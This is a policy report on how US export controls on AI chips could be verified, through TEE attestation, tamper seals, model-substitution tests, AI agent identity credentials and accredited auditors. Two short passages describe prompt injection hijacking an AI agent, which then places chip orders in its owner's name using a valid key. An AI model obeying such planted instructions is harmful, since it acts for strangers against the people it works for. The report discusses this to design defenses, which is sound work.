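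It may also have enough money at stake to justify a difficult attack. Speedmatrix's recorded order for 2,248 servers came to $547 million, or about $243,000 each. If defeating the protections cost $10,000 a server, that would add only about 4% to the price.

Research published in 2025 showed that an attacker with physical access to the server can break the protections of leading commercial TEEs. Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these products to resist such attacks. Nvidia likewise excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia considers these attacks highly impractical.

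The makers' reply is reasonable for the hospital, which can choose a cloud company with good physical security. It doesn't help BIS, because BIS is worried about the person with physical access.

A stolen key would do more damage here than in the hospital's case, where it might expose one server's data. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that anyone who obtains a chip's private key can forge its attestations. A dishonest owner could then produce seemingly valid evidence that a chip was running an approved program while it did something else or was in another country. If BIS trusted the signatures and reduced inspections, it might be worse off than with no attestation at all.

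Hiding a large cluster is much harder than forging one chip's attestations. If the auditor has a register of every chip's public key and requires a separate attestation from each chip, an owner who wants to conceal 2,000 chips needs 2,000 keys. The manufacturer can also revoke a key once somebody discovers that it was stolen. So attestation probably makes large-scale cheating harder, even when it can't prevent cheating on a single machine.

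The manufacturers are another weak point. Anyone who can certify new keys for Intel, AMD or Nvidia can create attestations for chips that don't exist. BIS may be comfortable relying on American companies, but a customer in Riyadh has reason to worry about what the US government could ask those companies to do. Gloria Z considers this dependence one of the hardest problems and open chip designs the best long-term answer. Outsiders could inspect an open design, but would still have trouble confirming that a factory had followed it.

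### Seals and inspectors

Ansari argues that hardware used for governance should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find, but doesn't need to be tamper-proof. He compares this with the IAEA, which puts seals on nuclear equipment and checks them on later visits. These seals can be breakable as long as nobody can break and replace one unnoticed.

For an AI server, the maker could photograph the inside, close the case with a seal that is hard to copy and send the records to an auditor. The server would then attest every day over the network. An inspector would occasionally visit to examine the seals on a random sample of servers and open a few to compare them with the photographs.

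Seals would fix one of the main weaknesses of inspections, which show only what was in the building on the day of the visit. If somebody breaks a seal in March, an auditor can still see the break in June. Attestation covers the software between visits, and the seals give the auditor a reason to believe the attestation.

The inspector doesn't have to notice every broken seal. In the earlier example of a site with 70 replicas among 700 servers, testing 20 at random gave an 88% chance of finding one. If the 70 have broken seals instead, and the inspector recognizes a broken seal only 60% of the time, each examination has a 6% chance of finding a problem. The chance of finding at least one is then:

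1 − (1 − 0.06)²⁰ ≈ 71%

After two visits by the same inspector, each with a new random sample, it is about 92%.

Apple already does something similar. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before closing the case and activating a tamper switch, then checks the server again when it reaches the data center. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process. This shows that a large company can routinely check thousands of servers this way, but Apple is protecting its own equipment from outsiders, so it has good reason to report tampering. Nobody has shown that the process works when the server's owner might be the one tampering.

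Data center staff would also break many seals for legitimate reasons, because they open servers to replace failed parts. The auditor would have to send someone to each repair, accept video of it or authorize a local engineer to apply new seals, and each option gives a dishonest owner a chance to cheat. Servers already in Johor are even harder to verify, because no one photographed and sealed them at the factory. An inspector could seal them now but couldn't rule out earlier tampering.

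Physical protection also matters for the most valuable models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND study that strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, to guard against the most capable thieves, including governments. RAND requires that it include protection against physical attacks, which ordinary commercial TEEs don't yet fully provide.

### Checking the answers instead of the machine

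A customer who only wants to know which model answered may not need a TEE. Ruiloba Portilla describes the risk of silent substitution, in which a provider promises one model and serves a cheaper one. Substitution can also affect safety testing, since customers can't tell whether they are using the version the testers examined.

A cryptographic proof would be the strongest evidence. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, similar to a hash of the weights. With each answer, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that this model produced the answer from the customer's input, so the customer doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware.

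Gloria Z reports that generating such proofs slows inference by several orders of magnitude. In 2024, zkLLM, a well-known system, needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Without the proof, a pass takes a fraction of a second, and a model makes one for each token it writes. Proofs may be worth the wait for a single disputed answer, but they are far too slow for an ordinary chat service.

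Statistical tests are much cheaper. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the promised model, then checks whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. Each prompt has to be sent several times because a model's answers are partly random.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) with about ten answers per prompt. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta released. Some providers may have compressed the model to save money or made mistakes in setting it up, so the results don't prove that all 11 cheated. But customers would have had little chance of noticing on their own.

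The test requires a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders can use it for open models but not for Claude or GPT. A provider that recognized the test prompts could also send only those to the real model.

In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the auditor reruns a random sample of recorded work. This makes it harder to cheat in that way, because the auditor chooses the sample after the provider has sent its answers. If the provider used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, rerunning 60 requests would give the auditor about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The auditor needs the weights, or supervised access to them.

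Gloria Z also suggests testing the chips without warning. An auditor could demand a calculation that uses a particular part of the model's weights, with a deadline so short that the chip could meet it only if those weights were already in its fast memory. A chip secretly running another model would miss the deadline.

| Method | What the checker has to trust | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
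| TEE attestation | The chip maker and the secrecy of the chip's keys | Less than 10% in the 2025 tests | An owner with physical access |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software | At least hundreds of times the normal work | Far too slow for everyday use |
| Statistical test | Its own copy of the model | A modest number of extra requests | The provider may recognize the test |
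| Rerunning samples | The provider's records and the machine used for reruns | A few dozen repeated requests | Needs access to the weights |

Rerunning samples looks like the best value for an auditor who can get the provider's cooperation. It can also support attestation, because a forged attestation won't help a provider whose answers don't match the rerun. But all four methods check only the work the provider declares. They can't show who sent a request or detect a customer who isn't in the records.

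### Who buys secure inference, and why?

Most of the visible demand for secure inference comes from privacy. Apple and Google use it to offer AI features that handle messages, photos and other personal data, and they pay for it as part of the product. Businesses can also buy it directly. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes one such service, Model Vault Encrypted, which keeps the cloud company from reading customers' data and uses Intel's attestation service as an outside check. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that a provider can't hand over data it can't read, even under a subpoena.

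Model developers have a different reason, which is to protect their weights. They have a strong financial motive to do so, since weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce fit on a few disks. But a developer that wants fast service in another country may have to put its model in somebody else's data center, and some customers want the model in their own building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe both uses. The developer keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key only to servers that pass attestation.

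The use of attestation for export compliance is still mostly hypothetical. Ruiloba Portilla argues that importers of American chips could use it to show that they are using the chips as declared. Attestation could help a company that runs a single approved model, or one that claims the November rule's exemption for recommender systems. An auditor could examine the ranking software once, and the chips could then attest every day that they were running it. The company would still need location checks, customer records and a way to account for chips that were running something else.

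TEEs could also provide evidence that a cloud company is meeting the condition on trained weights in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, if a key server released the keys to the weights only to approved machines. But the machines would be in China, under the control of the company making the promise, so the physical weakness of TEEs matters most here. BIS currently accepts the exporter's certification instead, which costs much less.

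## Can an AI agent's identity be verified, and would export controls require it?

A cloud company can check that a request came from software holding a particular key, and that a particular account authorized that software to act. Neither check shows who owns the company behind the account, and the November 2026 remote-access rule depends on that ownership. US export controls therefore don't currently require companies to verify agents. The firms building these checks mostly want to make payments safer and control access to business systems.

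### Which agent, for whom, and with what permission?

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) write in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a shop or cloud company needs to verify that such a request comes from an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific user, and that the user has permitted what the agent is trying to do.

AI agents are hard to identify because one model can run as thousands of separate copies with different users and instructions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an ID for each "instance", roughly one user's session with a model. The paper compares this to a tail number, which identifies a single aircraft rather than every Boeing 747. The ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as who runs the agent or what incidents it has caused. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic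 AI* (2025) proposes adding the agent's public key, an expiry date and a hash of the model's weights. However, a merchant would have to trust the operator to report the correct hash unless the hardware attests to it.

Many agents have no identity of their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, warns in *Back to the Future* that people commonly share their passwords with agents, so the records can't show whether the person or the agent took an action. Others give the agent an API key, a fixed code that lets software use a service, but anyone who finds the key can use it too.

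### An agent rents 150 chips

The Frankfurt neocloud from the earlier example already rents 650 H100s to Chinese companies and can rent 108 more to such customers without crossing the license threshold. An agent working for a biotech startup in Singapore now asks for 150. If the startup's ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai, the neocloud appears to need a license. If the parent is headquartered in Singapore, the 150 chips don't count toward the threshold.

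South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for logging in to one service with an account from another. Applied to this case, their design would work roughly as follows:

1. The startup's research director logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for people's accounts. It issues her an ID token, a signed record of who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets a token with its own identifier and a description of the software.
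3. She signs a delegation token, which contains hashes of the other two tokens so that nobody can attach it to a different agent. It lets the agent rent up to 150 H100s and spend up to $300,000, and it expires after a week.
4. The agent sends the neocloud its request and the tokens, and signs the request with its private key.
5. The neocloud checks the signatures, expiry date and limits. At $2.50 an hour per chip, 150 chips for 30 days cost $270,000, so the order is within the limit.

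The signature in step 4 can cover the web address, the time and a fresh random number, so nobody can copy the request and send it again later. The private key also stays with the agent, whereas an API key is sent with every request.

After these checks, the neocloud has good evidence of which agent is asking, whose account it is using and what the director allowed. It still doesn't know whether the 150 chips count toward the threshold. The identity provider can confirm that the director has an account, but normally has no reason to find out who owns her employer. Holland & Knight advise exporters and resellers to investigate customers' corporate structure and headquarters thoroughly. An agent could carry the findings, but only if someone had investigated and signed a statement of them.

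| Question | Evidence | Who vouches for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which software is acting? | Agent token and signed request | The agent's operator and the identity provider | Someone steals the key or hijacks the agent |
| Who is it acting for? | The director's ID token | The identity provider | The account is real but doesn't identify the company in law |
| What may it do? | Delegation token | The director | The limits are too loose, or she had no authority to rent chips |
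| Where is the parent's headquarters? | A separate ownership statement | Whoever traced the owners | The statement is false or out of date |

### Where the chain can fail

Chan, Kolt and colleagues give four conditions for trusting an ID. The ID must arrive unchanged, come from its claimed author and belong to the instance that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. Encryption and signatures can largely ensure the first three, but they can't make a careless or dishonest author reliable.

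*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of certification failing badly. TRUSTe, later TrustARC, certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. One study found that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others, probably because the worst sites had the most to gain from a certificate. A startup hiding a Chinese parent company would have a similar reason to look for a lenient issuer.

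An attacker can also take control of an honest company's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. The hijacked agent still has a valid key, so it might rent chips for a stranger in the startup's name, and its signature on the order would look like any other. The delegation token limits the damage, since the attacker can't use it to rent more than 150 chips or to place orders after it expires.

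Those limits have to be rules that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues don't think a model can reliably enforce an instruction such as "rent whatever the project needs". They suggest letting a model translate the instruction into precise limits, which the user then reviews. NIST warns that users who are asked for approval too often start clicking "allow" without reading.

The chain gets longer if the startup's agent asks a broker's agent to find cheaper chips. OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another. It assumes that a person is present to consent and that there is only one step of delegation, according to *AI Identity* (2026). No standard format exists for a longer chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that the recipient check every step and that nobody be able to pass on more permission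 than they received. If the startup's agent let the broker's agent rent 100 chips, the broker's agent couldn't then authorize a third agent to rent 120.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, estimates that each verification would take about 100 to 300 milliseconds, so checking a chain that needs five would take at most about a second and a half. But a chain can pass every check and still leave out the real customer. If the broker's agent places the order in the broker's own name, the neocloud sees a valid request from the broker and nothing about the startup. Neoclouds have the same problem with human resellers.

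### Registries and legal identity

An agent isn't a legal person, so a court or regulator needs a person or company to hold responsible. Chan, Wei and colleagues call the solution identity binding, which means verifying a legal identity, then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a car's license plate, which a registry links to a driver.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a registry for companies that AI agents run. An agent would sign its credential with a private key, and the other party would verify it much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Today, a lender checking whether someone is authorized to speak for a company might rely on phone calls, notarized documents or board resolutions, which would be far too slow for agents that make many small deals.

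Such credentials have mature technical standards but no widely trusted issuer, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and WSO2's Agent ID let a company record who is responsible for each of its agents. These records help with internal management but don't tie the agent to a registered legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry that would reject agents whose ownership was unclear.

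In the Singapore example, even that registry might establish only that the agent belongs to a registered Singaporean company. To be useful under the November rule, the registry would also have to identify the company's parent and check again whenever the company changed owners. This is ordinary know-your-customer work, which the agent's key doesn't make easier.

### What companies use now

Agent identity is most practical inside a single company, which controls both the agents and the systems they use. NIST started there with a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. The first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which are the Frankfurt neocloud's problem. The paper drew more than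 600 formal responses, but NIST was still planning the project in November, according to the conference listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025 as a call to action. In comments to NIST the following March, a group at the foundation still described the infrastructure for managing identity and access as "maturing in its use and deployment" (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

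Payment companies have gone further with agents that deal with outsiders. Visa and Mastercard can replace a card number with a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions, such as for one agent and up to a certain amount. A shop can then take an agent's payment without seeing the real card number. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) argues that controlling the transaction now matters more than controlling the shopper's interface. In October 2025, Visa also introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses signed requests to help shops tell approved agents from other bots.

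Visa and Mastercard had both released products for managing the risks of agents by September 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). They are also working with Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol meant to let their systems work together, so that an agent platform or marketplace doesn't need a separate arrangement for each (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*).

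These launches are little evidence of how many people use the products. In December 2025, Visa announced that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases through agents, on a network that handles hundreds of millions of payments a day. That count is a year old and has surely grown, but *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) found that many shoppers were still reluctant to let an agent make the final decision to buy.

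### Would export controls add much demand?

The best argument that export controls would require verifying an agent's identity is that agents make it easy to pose as many different customers. Chan, Wei and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. A buyer of computing could similarly have agents apply to many neoclouds in the names of different shell companies and keep each order small.

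If tracing a company's owners by hand takes two hours, checking 1,000 of those applications would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one employee. A neocloud can't safely skip the checks, because deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. It would have much less work if each applicant could present an ownership statement that a trusted issuer had already checked.

But that statement would be about the company, and a human buyer could present it just as well. The November rule applies the same way whether a person or a program placed the order. A neocloud can check the customer once when it opens an account, let the customer's agents use that account, and repeat the ownership check from time to time. For a $270,000 order, it can also afford to have an employee call the startup.

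Agent credentials would be more useful after the account is open. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires the buyer to have customer checks that "screen and prevent unauthorized remote access" (Federal Register, 2026). But an approved user could let its agent run jobs for somebody who isn't approved. Signed delegation records would help an auditor see who asked for each job, unless the approved user put its own name on every record.

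Other buyers already have stronger reasons to pay. Banks and shops lose money when an agent makes a fraudulent purchase, and employers lose data when an agent has too much access. NIST's concept paper suggested three possible uses for its project, none involving export controls: office work, security and software development. Two industry coalitions told NIST that without accountability "trust in agentic commerce will erode", as Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

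Most of the money for agent identity systems will therefore probably come from their use in payments, fraud prevention and access control. Export compliance might add one field to a credential, for the location of the ultimate parent company, and create some business for the firms that check it. Export compliance could matter more if neoclouds began letting agents open accounts and rent large numbers of chips with no person involved.

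### Privacy

Linking agents to legal identities makes it harder to use them anonymously. Chan, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this could expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. Attackers could also use leaked records to learn which agents work for valuable targets and which websites those agents often visit, then plant hidden instructions on those sites.

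The link doesn't have to be public, however. A trusted intermediary could keep the user's name and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. That would protect the user from the shop but not from the intermediary, whose records of names would attract hackers and governments.

Another approach is to reveal less. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a system in which an agent shows only the attributes needed for a particular check. The Singaporean startup could present a signed statement that its ultimate parent is outside the embargoed countries and Macau, without naming the parent. This would be enough for the neocloud to count its chips. But it would also prevent several neoclouds from noticing that they were all renting to the same group, so some of the privacy would weaken enforcement.

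A limit based on rental size seems a reasonable compromise. One H100 is about 0.13% of the threshold, so under the rule a neocloud has little reason to demand ID from a student renting one. A company that wants to rent 150 has a much weaker claim to anonymity. The neocloud would still have to watch for one buyer using hundreds of small accounts.

### The power of issuers

If most shops and cloud companies required AI agents to have a credential, whoever issued it could shut a business out by revoking it. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what software is allowed to do. Visa and Mastercard are well placed to take that position. A foreign company might also worry that the US government would press an American issuer to revoke the company's credentials.

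Open standards could spread this power among many issuers. South and colleagues point out that a recipient can check some kinds of credentials without relying on a central provider, which also makes it harder for one company to log everything an agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* would instead make the registry's operator answerable to a court or regulator. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps limiting how many requests those agents can make.

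Having many issuers would bring back the problem with TRUSTe, because issuers competing for paying customers may check less to win them. A neocloud has good reason to be selective, since it could lose its supply of chips by relying on a bad credential. It could accept several issuers for small orders and trace the owners itself when an order would take it over the threshold.

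## Who should do the checking, and who should pay?

Private auditors should probably do most of the routine checking, as long as the companies they audit neither choose them nor pay them directly. BIS has too few inspectors to do it alone, and chipmakers profit from the sales they would be checking. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors reported much more honestly when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. BIS doesn't yet accredit anyone to look for diverted chips.

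| Who checks | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Taxpayers | Legal authority, and no fee from the company | Too few people |
| The chipmaker | The chipmaker, which can raise its prices | Technical access, and the power to stop supplies | It wants the sale to go ahead |
| Auditors hired by the audited company | The audited company | Their number can grow with the market | Lenient auditors win more business |
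| Accredited auditors under government supervision | The audited company, or a fund it pays into | Their number can grow, and the government can bar bad ones | The government has to supervise them well |

### How much can BIS check itself?

BIS does about 1,500 end-use checks a year across every kind of goods it controls, and a single officer covers Southeast Asia and Australasia. Aarne and Grunewald recommend 840 visits a year for each million AI chips, so one million chips would take up more than half of that total. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully close the gap.

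Besides money, BIS has a problem keeping track of its checks. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit after delivery, or about one in 14,600. It never carried out 23 of the visits, and its managers didn't know this until the auditors told them. In another 76 cases, staff missed the deadline for processing the results, half the time by more than a year. BIS's case-tracking software can't alert staff to overdue visits.

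For a separate 2026 audit of BIS's controls on Russia and Belarus, the same office interviewed the eight specialists who choose which shipments to check. Most either didn't know BIS's selection guidelines or didn't use them. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. BIS replied that most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk, so the share of all exports it checks is a poor measure of its work. That is fair, but it makes the choice of shipments more important.

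BIS was also often slow to follow up. Officers found signs of a violation in 38 of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and couldn't complete another 94, for example because the company refused access or had no office at its stated address. BIS promptly put the companies on its watch list in only 26 of those 94 cases, and in 15 it hadn't done so at all. Private auditors could make many more visits, but someone at BIS would still have to read their reports and act on them.

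### The export-auditor proposal

In March 2026, Aarne and Grunewald proposed that BIS use independent, for-profit auditors to extend its reach. The system would work like this:

1. BIS accredits audit firms and approves each firm's audit plan.
2. For certain classes of goods, the importer has to hire an accredited firm.
3. The firm carries out its plan, normally with random on-site inspections, and tells BIS if it finds evidence of a violation.
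4. BIS can penalize a firm that doesn't carry out its plan.

For AI chips, the auditor would mainly check that the approved user still has them. The proposal also covers chipmaking machines, which are large and rarely smuggled. But factories have reportedly used legally exported machines to make chips more advanced than US rules allow, so the auditor might also have to check what the factory is producing.

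BIS could write the requirement into individual licenses, or it could create a license exception that lets exporters ship without the usual license if the importer uses an approved auditor. Buyers would probably prefer the exception because paying for an audit would get them their chips sooner. But BIS would no longer examine each sale in advance, so a bad auditor could do more damage.

Aarne and Grunewald suggest several kinds of firm that could do the checking: the Big Four accounting firms, manufacturers, new specialist firms, and inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV. BIS could let any firm that met its standards compete for customers, which should encourage cheaper ways of detecting diversion.

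They estimate, "with high uncertainty", that three full-time staff could start the program in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. BIS already does similar work, such as reviewing reports and arranging site visits, for the data centers it approves in advance. The estimate still looks optimistic, given how BIS has handled its own checks and how long the Defense Department took to build a supply of CMMC assessors.

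Avellar and Grunewald confirmed in July 2026 that there was no accreditation scheme for third-party auditors of chip exports. The closest equivalents are the American laboratories that must test H200s before they go to China, and the consulting firm that oversees security at the Saudi supercomputer Shaheen III. The laboratories' job ends when the chips leave the United States, and the firm's role depends on the terms of a single export license.

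The weakest part of the proposal is that the importer hires the auditor. Auditors who compete for importers' business may develop cheaper ways to detect diversion, but they may also win clients by detecting less of it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

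Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years at 473 plants. They left 240 plants to choose and pay their own auditors as before. For the other 233, chosen at random, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
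- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors hired by the plants themselves reported that 93% of readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Such false readings were about 80% less likely under the new arrangement.

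In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements. These firms reported more honestly on the plants that the researchers had assigned to them, so the difference doesn't come from better auditors.

In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

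The experiment supports the whole package more strongly than any one part. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but all the assigned auditors started receiving it at the same time. The regulator was also willing to act, having cut off water or power to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Honest reports would probably have less effect with an agency that was slow to follow up.

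Chip smugglers can also afford much larger bribes than a textile factory can. Suppose BIS re-checks 20% of audit visits and a re-check always exposes a false report. A bribe B is then unattractive only if the auditor's loss on being caught, L, is large enough:

0.2 × L > B

An auditor has to stand to lose more than $5 million to be deterred from taking a $1 million bribe. A large inspection company has that much to lose, but an individual inspector may not. BIS would therefore want to keep the inspectors' names secret until the visit, and perhaps send two inspectors from different firms to the largest sites.

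### Who should pay?

To apply the Gujarat arrangement to chips, BIS or a body it appoints could collect a fee for each chip, choose the auditor and pay for the visit. Based on Aarne and Grunewald's estimated cost, the visits would cost $2.50 per chip each year, and re-checking a fifth of the visits would add about 50 cents. If both cost ten times as much, the fee would be only $30 a year for a chip that costs about $50,000.

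The importer would bear the cost either way, but it could no longer reward a lenient auditor or withhold a fee from a strict one. Collecting the money from chipmakers at the first sale would be easier, because there are only a few of them and chips often pass through several resellers afterwards. Taxpayers could pay, but then the number of inspections would depend on how much Congress budgeted for them each year.

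A flat fee would give auditors less reason to look for cheaper methods. BIS could keep some competition by having accredited firms bid for all the audits in a region. The firms would then be trying to impress BIS. The experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept such a fee, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

### Privacy seals and a hacked certificate authority

When companies pay for a certificate that nobody requires, those that get it can be less trustworthy than those that don't, as happened with TRUSTe, a lenient certifier of websites' privacy policies. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million popular websites, using SiteAdvisor's automated tests for problems such as spam and spyware. Of 924 TRUSTe-certified sites, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites.

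A certificate should make a customer more confident only if good sites are more likely to have one than bad sites:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the figures were 0.17% and 0.38%, so its seal was a slight warning sign. Its membership also worsened over time. None of the 28 sites it certified by January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did.

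TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when Edelman circulated it earlier. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as how many emails a site sent, so a site could fail the tests without breaking those rules. TRUSTe's handling of complaints is harder to defend. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

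BBBOnLine, a rival seal program, examined applicants more carefully, and only 3 of its 287 members in the sample failed, too few to rule out luck. It also had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and eventually stopped accepting new members. When certificates are optional, the strict certifier can easily end up with less business. Compulsory chip audits would keep the worst companies from avoiding audits, but importers could still look for the most lenient auditor unless BIS chose the auditor.

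DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, failed even though an auditor had approved it. An intruder broke into its servers in June 2011 and issued fraudulent certificates, including one for Google. Until the scandal, DigiNotar's website displayed a report stating that it complied with a European standard for certificate issuers, according to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*. Investigators found that the company had neglected basic security, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011).

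DigiNotar revoked some of the certificates but told nobody. The breach became public weeks later, after someone in Iran saw a warning while logging in to Gmail and posted about it online. By then, somebody had apparently intercepted the Gmail traffic of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, concluded that this kind of spying was probably the intruder's aim.

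Microsoft, Mozilla and Google then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, SecurityWeek reports. The Dutch government could not drop DigiNotar as easily, because its own digital identity system used the company's certificates. The government took control of DigiNotar and warned residents that they could no longer trust the system, according to Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*.

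The DigiNotar case is a reason for chip audits to have a short legal deadline for reporting failures and a way for outsiders to report problems. It is also a reason to accredit several auditors, so that BIS can bar one without stopping exports.

### Should a chipmaker check its own customers?

Nvidia could check its customers more cheaply than anyone else. It knows its chips, already has tracking software (Fleet Intelligence), and can refuse to sell to a company that won't cooperate. But it has much more at stake in each result than an ordinary auditor. An inspection might earn an audit firm a few thousand dollars, while Speedmatrix's recorded order for H200 servers was worth $547 million. Nvidia also has a strong reason to avoid being caught helping smugglers, because BIS could restrict its other exports.

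These incentives can keep a warning from the people who most need it. Nvidia, for example, stopped selling to Megaspeed without telling the US government.

Relying on customers' statements is another weakness. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are essentially the customer's own claims, and that companies planning to divert goods won't admit it. If BIS accepts Nvidia's word about a customer, and Nvidia has accepted the customer's, no independent party has checked those claims.

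BIS can't assign chipmakers to customers at random, but it could have someone else repeat a random fifth of Nvidia's checks. It could also require Nvidia to report within days whenever it stops selling to a customer or a customer refuses a visit. With both measures in place, Nvidia's checks would be a useful first screen. Aarne and Grunewald would let manufacturers become accredited auditors, but the Gujarat results are a good reason not to let a chipmaker audit its own customers.

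### What AI developers let auditors see

Outside audits of AI developers raise similar questions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, for all developers of leading models. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

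Chip audits need a similar scale to distinguish a report based on the owner's documents from one based on an unannounced visit and signed replies from the chips. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. Conclusions about a neocloud could lapse when a customer gets a new owner or the neocloud links two sites.

In January, most outside assessments relied on public information. Developers have since given evaluators much more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI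 can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

This access goes well beyond what most outside assessors had in January and may come close to level 2. But the developers offered it voluntarily and chose the evaluators, so the evaluators have some reason to stay on good terms with them.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts, so that developers can't shop for an easy auditor, and research into other ways of paying auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees American financial auditors, could revoke an audit firm's accreditation. Several contributors work for organizations that would do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, but these recommendations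 would restrict their employers too.

### When an auditor misses diversion

An auditor who makes no mistakes can still miss diverted chips. Even at the inspection rate that Aarne and Grunewald recommend, honest auditors would miss one diversion in 20 for at least six months. If auditors had to pay for every miss, careful firms might refuse the work, because a single missed cluster could be worth more than they earn in several years.

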